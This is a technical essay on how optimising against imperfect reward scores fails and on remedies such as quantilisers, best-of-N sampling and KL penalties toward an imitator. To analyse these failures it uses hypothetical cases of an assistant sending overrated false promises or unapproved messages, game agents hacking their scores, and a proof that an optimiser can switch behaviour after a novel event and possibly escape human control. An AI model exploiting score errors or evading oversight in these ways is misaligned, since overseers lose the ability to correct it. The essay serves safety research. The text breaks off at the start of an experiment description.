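At the ideal balance, $s = c = 0$ and $V = 0$. An assistant that maximises speed alone uses up all the time it could spend on care. The true value falls to about $-1.1$ at $s = 1$, $-18$ at $s = 3$ and $-146$ at $s = 5$. Extra speed beyond the ideal balance can add at most 1 point in total, while the harm from carelessness grows without limit.

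This theorem supports Yudkowsky's concern about omissions but does not refute Grace's point about small errors. In the content example, suppose the score includes all four features but gives one 10 per cent too much weight and another 10 per cent too little. Maximising this score produces a true value of 19.95 out of a possible 20. Slightly wrong weights can therefore do little harm even where omitting a feature would do serious damage.

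The theorem also assumes that once resources run out, more of one feature always means less of another. In practice, features often support each other. A prompt reply can make a client feel looked after, and keeping clients happy may be the most efficient way to earn revenue. An omitted feature may do well for a while because it helps with something in the score, but the AI no longer has that reason to maintain it if it finds a more efficient way to get the same result.

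### Freezing what is missing and changing the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to stop the AI from affecting any feature that the score omits. Every gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain, because the omitted features stay the same. They acknowledge that this is hard, since the omitted features are presumably numerous and unknown. For example, an assistant can't easily hold a client's trust constant if nobody has told it that trust matters.

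The other remedy is for a person to watch the results and keep changing the score. This fails if the AI can be arbitrarily wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she reacts. Her best option in that case is to switch it off immediately. If the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only as much as the gain in score requires, then regularly changing the score can guarantee improvement.

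The designers include in the score the features that currently add the most true value per unit of resources. At the start of the content example, an extra unit spent on revenue or engagement adds about seven times as much true value as one spent on diversity or well-being, so they include revenue and engagement. This advantage shrinks as those two improve, and it disappears when all four features reach 5. The designers have to change the score or stop the AI before then, because an AI that kept using the old score would go past that point.

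Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If each round lets the AI trade only the most worthwhile feature against the least worthwhile one, and freezes everything else, the process converges on the best possible outcome. This works only if the AI moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they change its score. The designers must also notice when the omitted features decline, which is difficult if they left those features out because they couldn't measure them or hadn't thought of them.

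### Random errors and the shape of their tails

A score can lead an optimiser astray even when it omits nothing. Suppose that

$$U = V + X,$$

where $U$ is the score of a randomly chosen reply, $V$ its true value and $X$ an error independent of $V$. If $V$ and $X$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they contribute equally on average to any given score, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

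Selecting for a higher score always raises the expected true value, although half of the apparent gain is error. The best-scoring of 100 replies has an expected true value of about 1.8, and the best of 10,000 has about 2.7. If the errors were three times as large, the true value would average a tenth of the score, but it would still rise as the score rose.

The result changes if large errors are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large number falls more slowly than any exponential. One example is an error with the density

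$$f(x) = \frac{1}{(2 + x^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Typical errors are not much larger than before, since half lie within 0.82 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the normal distribution. But about one in 200 is greater than 10, which almost never happens with normal errors. The table shows the expected true value at each score when $V$ is still normal.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
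|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |

With heavy-tailed error, a score of 3 is a better sign than a score of 10. A reply could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two moderately rare events are much more likely than one extremely rare one. With the heavy-tailed error, the second combination is about 37,000 times as likely as the first.

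Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a general version in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to a 2023 post. If the error belongs to a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed distributions, and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Demanding an ever higher score therefore ends up no better than choosing at random. If instead the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as $t$ rises.

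The effect of optimisation depends on how heavy the tail of the error is compared with the tail of the true value. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, true value still accounts for half of a high score on average, but the top-scoring reply is equally likely to be excellent or to owe almost all of its score to error. An inventor backing the most promising of thousands of ideas might accept those odds, but a sales representative answering an important client probably would not.

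Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic because selection loses all its benefit. The outcome need not be catastrophic in the ordinary sense, since a random reply from a competent imitator would usually be fine. The heavy-tailed example suggests that selecting less strictly can partly remedy the problem. Choosing at random from the 6 per cent of replies that score at least 3 gives an average true value of 0.68, while choosing from the 0.5 per cent that score at least 10 gives 0.20. Quantilisers build on a related idea.

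### What reward models' scores look like

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text had heavy tails, but an optimiser that starts from a chat model is unlikely to write random text.

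Sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, so the experimenters also ran an automated search for text that the larger model would overrate. The best text it found scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average. That is reassuring about this model and this search, though a better search might have found text that scored higher.

If scores don't have heavy tails, that suggests the errors don't either. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. A score based on sales or the number of people who share a post seems more likely to have extreme values than one based on raters' judgements of short answers. Capping the score would prevent a few enormous errors from dominating an average, but many overrated replies could still tie for the highest score.

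In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of optimisation on language models directly, in experiments that are now mainly a historical reference. According to a summary by Kwa and colleagues, performance on the true objective rose at first, then fell once training had moved the model too far from where it started. This pattern resembles both the recommendation example and the heavy-tailed column of the table, so we can't tell from the curve alone what kind of error caused it. The cause matters because reducing random noise in the ratings would not correct for a feature that the score leaves out.

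### Errors that follow the harm

The theorems about tails assume that the error is independent of the true value, but Kwa and colleagues say that reward models seem to violate this assumption. For example, an elaborate proposal can do more good or harm than a simple one and is also harder to judge.

If the error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score can never do worse on average than choosing at random. For any fixed error $x$, a reply reaches the threshold $t$ only if its true value is at least $t - x$, and excluding lower true values cannot lower the average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that selection can do far worse than chance when the error depends on the true value, even if the errors average zero at every level of true value.

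Suppose most of the assistant's drafts are worth between 0 and 1 and get accurate scores. One draft in a thousand makes a promise that the company cannot keep, and is worth $-100$. Half of these drafts get a learned score of $+100$ and the other half get $-300$. Their average score is correct, so a test for bias would not detect the errors. These promises lower the expected value of a randomly chosen draft by only about 0.1 points. But an assistant that sends the highest-scoring draft will send one of the overrated drafts whenever one is available.

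| Drafts the assistant considers | Chance that it sends an overrated promise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

The scoring method is the same in every row, but a stronger search finds its rare errors more often. A reward model that works well with a weak optimiser may therefore fail with a stronger one. The numbers are artificial, but the pattern is plausible for persuasive falsehoods, which score well because readers don't notice they are false. The same pattern makes the closed complaints dangerous, because the action that hides a problem causes both the harm and the good score.

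### Whether anyone can stop in time

If the true value rises before it falls, a developer could stop optimising near the peak. The score does not show where the peak is, because it keeps rising afterwards. To find the peak, the developer needs a separate measure of the true value, such as fresh judgements from people who have more time or information than the original raters. If these people make the same mistakes as the original raters, their judgements will not show the peak either.

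People also have to be able to stop the optimisation before the harm is permanent. The recommendation company could notice that its community was suffering and go back to the old ranking, though some users might not return. The assistant that overrates promises could do permanent harm with a single email. If it considers only ten drafts for each email, it will send about five harmful promises in a thousand emails. If the first one causes trouble that the representative can put right, she can correct the score and perhaps avoid the other four, but correcting the score won't save the company if the first promise has already bankrupted it.

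Limiting each search is therefore not enough when the assistant searches many times and a single failure can't be undone. Writing ten drafts for each of a thousand emails gives the assistant as many chances to find an overrated promise as writing 10,000 drafts of one email. An imperfect score is fairly safe for choosing between a few familiar replies that the representative can withdraw, provided the score accounts for everything important that those replies affect. It can be disastrous if the assistant searches widely among actions nobody has rated and carries out the highest-scoring one before anyone can check it.

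## Choosing at random among the better human-like actions (quantilisation)

An assistant that searches hard for the highest-scoring draft may send one that the representative would almost never have written. A quantiliser reduces this risk by limiting how much more likely the assistant is than a trusted source to take any given action. Jessica Taylor proposed the design as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says a quantiliser behaves like a compromise between a person and a system that maximises expected utility.

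The quantiliser needs a base distribution, a learned score and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1.

1. Take the base probability of each action in the present situation, from the representative's records or from an imitator.
2. Rank the actions by learned score.
3. Go down the ranking until the actions have a combined base probability of $q$, and discard the rest. If the last action takes the total past $q$, count only the part that fits.
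4. Choose one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for it.

The table shows an invented case with four possible replies to a complaint and $q = 0.1$.

| Reply | Learned score | Base probability | Quantiliser's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise a refund the company cannot pay | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Explain the fault and offer a call | 6 | 0.079 | 0.79 |
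| Explain the fault | 4 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Ask for the order number | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

A maximiser would make the false promise in response to every complaint, while this quantiliser makes it once in a hundred. With $q = 1$, the system imitates the base. As $q$ approaches 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action that has any base probability. The fraction $q$ is measured by base probability, not by the number of options, so an assistant that thought of a thousand wordings for the false promise would be no more likely to make it, because the wordings would share the same base probability of 0.001.

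### The limit on harm

Write $D(a)$ for the base probability of an action and $Q(a)$ for the quantiliser's. Step 4 divides the probabilities of the surviving actions by $q$ so that they add up to one, which means that

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the learned score leaves out. It can be zero or any positive number. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

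$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base, even if the designers don't know what the hidden costs are. The limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantiliser and 100 times for a 0.01-quantiliser. If the representative would cause some disaster with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser based on her true behaviour would cause it with probability at most one in 10,000.

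In the earlier example of a score with an average error of 0.001 points, a maximiser could lose 1,000 points, but a 0.01-quantiliser's choice is overrated by at most 0.1 points on average.

Older proposals for limiting optimisation lack this guarantee. A satisficer, for example, takes the first action whose score passes a threshold, and an extreme action can pass as easily as a moderate one. MIRI notes the common objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if people in the base distribution hardly ever would.

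### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose designers know only that the hidden costs are never negative and that the base has an expected cost of at most $k$. Taylor proved that, of all the rules guaranteed to have an expected cost of at most $k/q$, the quantiliser has the highest expected score.

To see why, imagine a rule that takes some action $a$ with a probability $S(a)$ greater than $D(a)/q$. An adversary could put all the hidden cost on that action, setting it at $k/D(a)$. The base would then have an expected cost of exactly $k$, but the rule's would be

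$$S(a) \times \frac{k}{D(a)} > \frac{k}{q}.$$

Every acceptable rule must therefore keep each action's probability at or below $D(a)/q$. A quantiliser gets the highest expected score within these limits by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

The same argument applies to some designs that seem cautious. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers systems that add a bonus for human-like actions to the score and then pick the action with the highest total. If that action has a base probability of 0.001, the system takes it 1,000 times as often as a person would. With a continuous range of actions, each has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

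The theorem assumes worst-case costs, so designers who know more about the costs can do better. In the heavy-tailed example from the discussion of random errors, expected true value was highest at a score of about 3 and fell steadily at higher scores. A designer who knew this would discard actions with the very highest scores as well as those with low scores, whereas a quantiliser discards only those with low scores.

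### Choosing the fraction

A smaller $q$ raises the expected score but also the possible harm. Suppose the base's expected hidden harm is 0.05 and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The top fraction $q$ then has an average score of $10 - 5q$.

| $q$ | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.0 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
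| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

The best choice here is $q = 0.1$. Lowering $q$ to 0.01 gains less than half a point of score and removes the whole advantage over imitation. But the developers can see only the score, which keeps improving as $q$ falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilisers because lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also raises the question of how to estimate the base's expected error. If the true figure in this example were 0.5 instead of 0.05, $q = 0.1$ would guarantee no more than imitation does.

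*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) did not settle when a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it gained experience. No threshold helps if high-scoring actions are always harmful. For example, if the only way to make the list of open complaints very short is to close them unanswered, the top-ranked actions are harmful, and a quantiliser will choose among them.

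### Plans with several steps

The guarantee covers a single choice, but an assistant makes many. Suppose the assistant can do some serious harm only by exporting the client list, turning off the approval setting and then sending a mass mailing. If the representative would have a 1% chance of taking each step after taking the ones before it, she would have a one in a million chance of taking all three.

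If each step is in the top 1 per cent of actions by score, a 0.01-quantiliser that chooses again at every step will take all three with certainty. Each choice stays within the limit of a 100-fold increase in probability, but over three steps these increases can multiply to a million-fold. If the assistant instead ranks whole plans once and picks from the top 1 per cent, the three-step plan has a probability of at most one in 10,000.

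Selecting less strictly at every step doesn't solve the problem for long tasks. To keep the overall ceiling at 100 over three steps, the assistant would have to choose from the top 22 per cent each time. Over 100 steps, it would have to choose from the top 95.5 per cent, which is close to plain imitation.

Repeated selection is acceptable when the harms simply add up, but limits on the separate choices can't rule out a harm that comes from the pattern. Say the representative gives a very large discount in 1 per cent of her quotes, and these quotes score well because clients accept them quickly. A 0.01-quantiliser might give the discount in every quote. If the only harm is the money lost on each sale, the expected total is at most 100 times hers. But a firm that can absorb five such discounts a year may not survive 500, and the representative would essentially never give 500 in a row.

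Ranking whole plans is hard because a plan for a month of correspondence has to cover whatever clients might write back. The assistant would have to rank complete policies and predict how each would turn out. The limit also applies to good plans. If an excellent plan needs 20 unusual steps, each with a base probability of 0.01, its base probability is $10^{-40}$, and a quantiliser that ranks plans once with $q = 0.01$ will almost certainly never choose it.

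### Hidden effects that can be good or bad

The proof of the limit on harm assumes that every effect the score leaves out is harmful. But people's ordinary actions also have benefits that a score misses. For example, a representative who admits a product's fault may lose the sale but gain the client's trust. Carey analyses this case by writing true value as the score plus a hidden effect that may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the average hidden effect in the demonstrations is no worse than $-k$.

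If hidden effects can be as good as $+c$ but no better, the quantiliser's expected true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $k = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, the guarantee in the table was 9.0. Allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 point reduces it to zero. For example, suppose nine-tenths of the representative's actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the other tenth have a hidden cost of 9.5. The average hidden effect is $-0.05$, so her record looks fine. If the costly tenth are also the highest-scoring actions, the quantiliser chooses only among those and loses the benefits that offset their cost.

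Under other assumptions, there is no reason to quantilise. Carey proves that if hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the score or imitating, never from anything in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Designers could try to avoid this by counting harms separately and ignoring benefits. The original bound then holds, but the base's expected harm may be very large. In the example it is 0.95 instead of 0.05, so the quantiliser's expected harm can reach 9.5. Taylor recognised this weakness, and MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The guarantee is most useful for a narrow task where the score already includes nearly everything good the demonstrator does and the remaining danger is rare, serious harm.

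### Experiments with three games

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the true aim. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forwards without falling. In the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

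| Task | Recorded human runs | Score | True aim | Quantilisers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Much better at $q = 0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points, with a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

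To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the recorded runs by score and used behavioural cloning on the top fraction. Ranking whole runs avoids multiplying the ceiling at every step. Carey compared the quantiliser with an imitator trained on all the runs and a reinforcement learner that maximised the score.

The reinforcement learners got high scores in all three tasks but did badly on the true aim. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finishing line, and the robot leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilisers did better than the reinforcement learners every time, even in the two tasks where the theory gave no guarantee.

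The quantilisers clearly beat imitation in only one task, Hopper, where human players who leaned further forward also tended to do better on the true aim. Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions, because its hidden effect was only ever a penalty, but quantilising did not help there.

Small samples may explain part of this. The top 1 per cent is about 38 runs for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network. The theorem also applies to exact probabilities, which a cloned network only approximates. These results support quantilising over unrestricted maximising, but they are weak evidence that it improves on plain imitation. A modern model that can generate thousands of candidates would allow a fairer test.

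### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Developers of language models already use a method that resembles quantilising. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model generates $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The probability that a given answer appears at least once in $N$ draws is at most $N$ times its base probability, so the system returns it with at most $N$ times that base probability. A quantiliser with $q = 1/N$ has the same limit.

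Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. They prove that the KL divergence from the best-of-N policy to the base is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For $N = 100$ it is about 3.6 nats. They also show that the returned answer beats a fresh draw from the base, as judged by the score, at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 99.0 per cent for $N = 100$.

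When each answer is rare, a 0.01-quantiliser has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base distribution and beats a random draw from the base 99.5 per cent of the time. Neither the quantiliser nor best-of-100 can make an answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base. The quantiliser has the higher expected score within that limit, as the optimality theorem requires. Best-of-100 scores a little lower because about 37 per cent of the time none of its 100 draws is in the top 1 per cent.

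In the example of the assistant that overrates false promises, one draft in 2,000 was an overrated promise. The ceiling for best-of-10 is therefore 0.5 per cent, which is almost exactly how often the assistant sends one. For best-of-1,000, the ceiling is 50 per cent and the actual rate is 39 per cent. At $N = 10{,}000$, the ceiling is above 100 per cent, so it gives no protection.

To get closer to a true quantiliser, the system could draw 10,000 answers, keep the best 100 and return one of them at random. Drawing 100,000 and keeping 1,000 would make the approximation more accurate without making the selection stricter. In best-of-N, drawing more answers also makes the selection stricter, so using more computing power increases the risk.

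### Recent versions

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem for a score that is accurate on typical answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at most

$$\frac{R\,C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is the score's root-mean-square error on answers from the base, and $C$ measures how far the better policy departs from the base. Take $R = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The limit is 0.11 at $N = 100$ and 0.04 at $N = 1{,}000$, but at a million it is 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that some problems really do produce growing losses of this kind. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the score went on rising.

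Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives no weight to answers that score below a threshold, and more weight to answers the further they score above it. A setting that does not depend on $N$ limits how much more likely any answer can become. Extra draws then improve the approximation, and performance cannot fall below a fixed level. InferenceTimePessimism differs from a quantiliser mainly in favouring the highest scores within the selected group.

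Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than this more complicated method in practice. They measure quality by win rate, the chance that an answer is truly better than one from the base, and prove that best-of-N is optimal on that measure if the developer chooses $N$ well. It can still exploit errors in the score when $N$ is too large, so they propose a variant that penalises making answers more than $M$ times as likely as in the base. A quantiliser with $1/q \le M$ would incur no penalty, so this variant is one of the recent methods most similar to quantilisation.

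A win rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because a ruinous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. An assistant that wins 99 per cent of its comparisons could still bankrupt a company with one of its losing answers.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues (2026) lower the score of answers that look unlike the model's typical output, and report that this greatly reduces the exploitation of errors in best-of-N. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, but also tested it on harder mathematics and general reasoning. However, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that cautious methods often stifle the exploration needed to find very good answers.

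These are practical methods for language models, but work on quantilisers themselves has remained largely theoretical. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, calls them more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists them among designs that might prevent harm from a faulty reward even when nobody can detect the bad behaviour during training.

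### Asking a model for better work

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn suggests using a language model as the quantiliser's base distribution. A developer could train the model on human text, then prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to carry out the task. The developer could also describe the person as extremely capable. Sampling many responses and keeping the best would approximate a quantiliser.

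A single piece of probability theory covers both methods. If a condition $C$ holds for a fraction $P(C)$ of the model's outputs, then

$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(C)} \le \frac{P(a)}{P(C)}.$$

When $C$ means "scores in the top fraction $q$", the result is exactly a quantiliser. When $C$ means "written by someone extremely capable", and one author in 1,000 is that capable, conditioning makes no output more than 1,000 times as likely. Asking for rarer abilities therefore weakens the guarantee in the same way as lowering $q$. This assumes that the model conditions correctly on its prompt, which real models do only roughly.

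Jermyn concludes that quantilising offers little advantage over the model it starts from, because it adds danger to the extent that it adds power. A single sample from a model of a good person is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. More selective sampling might produce the work of a brilliant biologist, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. It also requires many more samples. Each halving of $q$ doubles the number needed, so 100 samples allow fewer than seven halvings. Jermyn thinks developers might do better to train a larger model for longer.

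A commenter replied that a quantiliser is meant to be safer than a maximiser, not safer than an imitator. The commenter thought quantilisers were useful where the training distribution was safe and the task did not need much filtering. They also thought that training another model on the filtered outputs might avoid the extra computation.

Jermyn's conclusion seems too pessimistic for modest tasks. Suppose one in ten of the representative's replies is excellent and one in a million is disastrous. With an accurate score, a 0.1-quantiliser could write an excellent reply every time, while the chance of a disaster would rise to no more than one in 100,000. Both chances grow by a factor of up to ten, but excellent replies were already common. This advantage disappears when the useful behaviour is as rare as the harmful behaviour.

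Another commenter proposed training a model on its own better outputs, so that the standard of its ordinary work gradually rises. Jermyn was not reassured, because gradual changes could still produce a dangerous system. Each round of training on the top 10 per cent can make an output up to 10 times as likely, so after three rounds it can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

### Dangerous plans and an untrustworthy base

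For any harm whose base probability is at least $q$, the ceiling is 100 per cent or more, so the guarantee gives no protection. This matters most for ambitious tasks. If people would find a successful plan only one time in a billion, a quantiliser needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably. It then has no protection against harmful plans that are equally rare or more common. A low $q$ is also a poor safeguard against malicious behaviour if the base includes malicious people.

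MIRI mentions a version called targeted-impact quantilisation, which would limit the system's impact in a restricted domain without requiring low impact overall. Jermyn could not see how its selection rule differed from that of ordinary quantilisation.

*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI answers that a quantiliser would be very unlikely to delegate to a maximiser, because doing so would be very rare in the base distribution. This is reasonable for an email assistant but less convincing for an assistant to AI engineers, who train systems to maximise a reward as part of their ordinary work.

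The other weak point is the base. *Embedded Agency* compares a good base to a heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so a random pick is very likely safe, but it raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. In practice the base is a learned imitator, so the guarantee limits harm relative to the imitator, not the person. Suppose the representative would reveal a client's prices once in a million messages, but the imitator does so once in a thousand. A 0.01-quantiliser built on the imitator could reveal them in one message out of ten.

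## Optimising while staying close to a learned imitator

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any single action can become. Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty introduced earlier, which lowers the model's learned score by $\lambda$ times its overall divergence from an imitator, $\pi_0$. The imitator is usually the same model before this stage of training. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those people judged, and the penalty should keep the policy's responses similar to those. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust $\lambda$ during training to hold the divergence near a target.

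The policy that does best on this objective gives each response $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\, e^{\text{score}(a)/\lambda},$$

so the score acts on the probability exponentially. Take the four possible replies to a complaint from the discussion of quantilisers. The imitator promises an impossible refund once in a thousand complaints, and this promise scores 100 while the other replies score 6 or less. With $\lambda = 50$, the trained assistant makes the promise 0.7 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 20$ it does so 11 per cent of the time, and with $\lambda = 10$, 94 per cent. Halving the penalty can therefore turn an occasional disaster into the usual reply.

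### What 10 nats allow

If the imitator does something with probability $p$, a system can do it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of $\ln(1/p)$ nats. Since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, a limit of 10 nats allows the system to always do anything that the imitator does with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. With a limit of 20 nats, the threshold is about 1 in 485 million.

Doing something only some of the time is cheaper. Raising its probability from $p$ to $P$ costs at least

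$$P \ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

| Probability under the imitator | Cost of 1% | Cost of 50% | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 22,026 | 0.04 nats | 4.3 nats | 10 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 nats | 13.1 nats | 27.6 nats |

A limit of 10 nats on KL divergence gives almost no protection against a disaster that happens one time in a hundred, because KL divergence is an average. A rare event adds little to it, even when the system has made that event 10,000 times as likely.

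The effect of the budget also depends on how much behaviour it covers. If the email assistant can use 10 nats on every message, a plan that takes three messages can use 30 nats, which is enough to make certain something the imitator would do with a probability of about one in ten trillion. If 10 nats must cover a thousand messages, the average is 0.01 nats per message, but the assistant can still use all 10 on one message.

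### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The budget limits how far the system can diverge from the imitator, but the system may diverge much further from the representative. Cohen and colleagues study this gap in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025). Their simplest counterexample is like the earlier case, in which the representative never sends a message without approval and the imitator sends one without approval 1 per cent of the time. A system that behaves exactly like this imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from her. This holds for any error rate above zero.

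Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence can be small from each of two distributions to a third and still be large between the two. Training an imitator on records keeps the divergence from person to imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from system to imitator small. The divergence from system to person, which is the one that matters for safety, can still be large.

An optimiser can make this worse by seeking out the imitator's mistakes. Suppose the representative has never sent a message without her manager's approval. After $n$ approved messages, a simple Bayesian imitator with a uniform prior over how often she does so will assign probability $1/(n+2)$ to the next message being unapproved. After about 22,000 messages, a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator is enough to make certain that the next message goes out without approval. Doubling the number of messages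 would raise the required divergence by only 0.69 nats, and raising it to 20 nats would take nearly 500 million messages.

### Switching after something new happens

In that example, each further unapproved message would also add to the system's divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more weight. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, a system can pursue its score almost optimally for the rest of its run with only limited total divergence from the imitator.

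If the assistant's records end in 2029, the first message dated 2030 is an unprecedented event that takes few words to describe. The proof follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the representative's actions.
2. Write a second program that copies it until the first message dated 2030, then searches for a policy with an expected score above some target and follows that policy.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. The extra code has to recognise the event, compute the score, specify the target and run the search.
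4. Both programs made identical predictions about every record so far, so the evidence cannot separate them. The second keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
5. The same is true for every program the learner considers. When 2030 arrives, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring policy at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight.
6. A system that follows that policy has a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, however long it continues.

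If the extra code took 40 bits, an invented figure, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of about one in a trillion. An assistant that only sampled from the imitator would almost certainly never make the switch, but one that maximised its score could make it with certainty using less than 28 nats of its budget. It could also imitate perfectly until 2030 without using any of that budget.

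This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument that plain imitation is safe. They argued that a program that switches behaviour is longer and therefore less probable, so an imitator is unlikely to follow it. That low probability gives much less protection against an optimiser that is searching for such a program.

The theorem does not establish whether the high-scoring policy is harmful. To argue that it could be, Cohen and colleagues draw on other work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete scores. They find it fairly plausible that an advanced system could get a near-maximal score permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If so, a penalty that allows near-maximal scores has failed, even if the people the system imitates would never behave that way. The theorem is less alarming for a weak system or a score that peaks at something harmless.

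More records do not remove the problem, because the bound does not depend on how many there are. They help only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. The length of that description grows extremely slowly. After a billion actions, the ten-billionth is still to come, and after that the $10^{100}$th, which takes only a few more symbols to write down. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

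It is uncertain how far this argument applies to neural networks, because no real learner considers every program and nobody knows how improbable, in bits, a sudden change of behaviour would be under a language model. If the answer were thousands of bits, a limit of 20 nats would be ample protection. The argument does identify a specific weakness to test for, which is that imitators may give too much probability to simple behaviour that people would not show.

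### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this weakness in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. One copy played a student in a conversation, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Mixtral without the reinforcement learning served as the imitator. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

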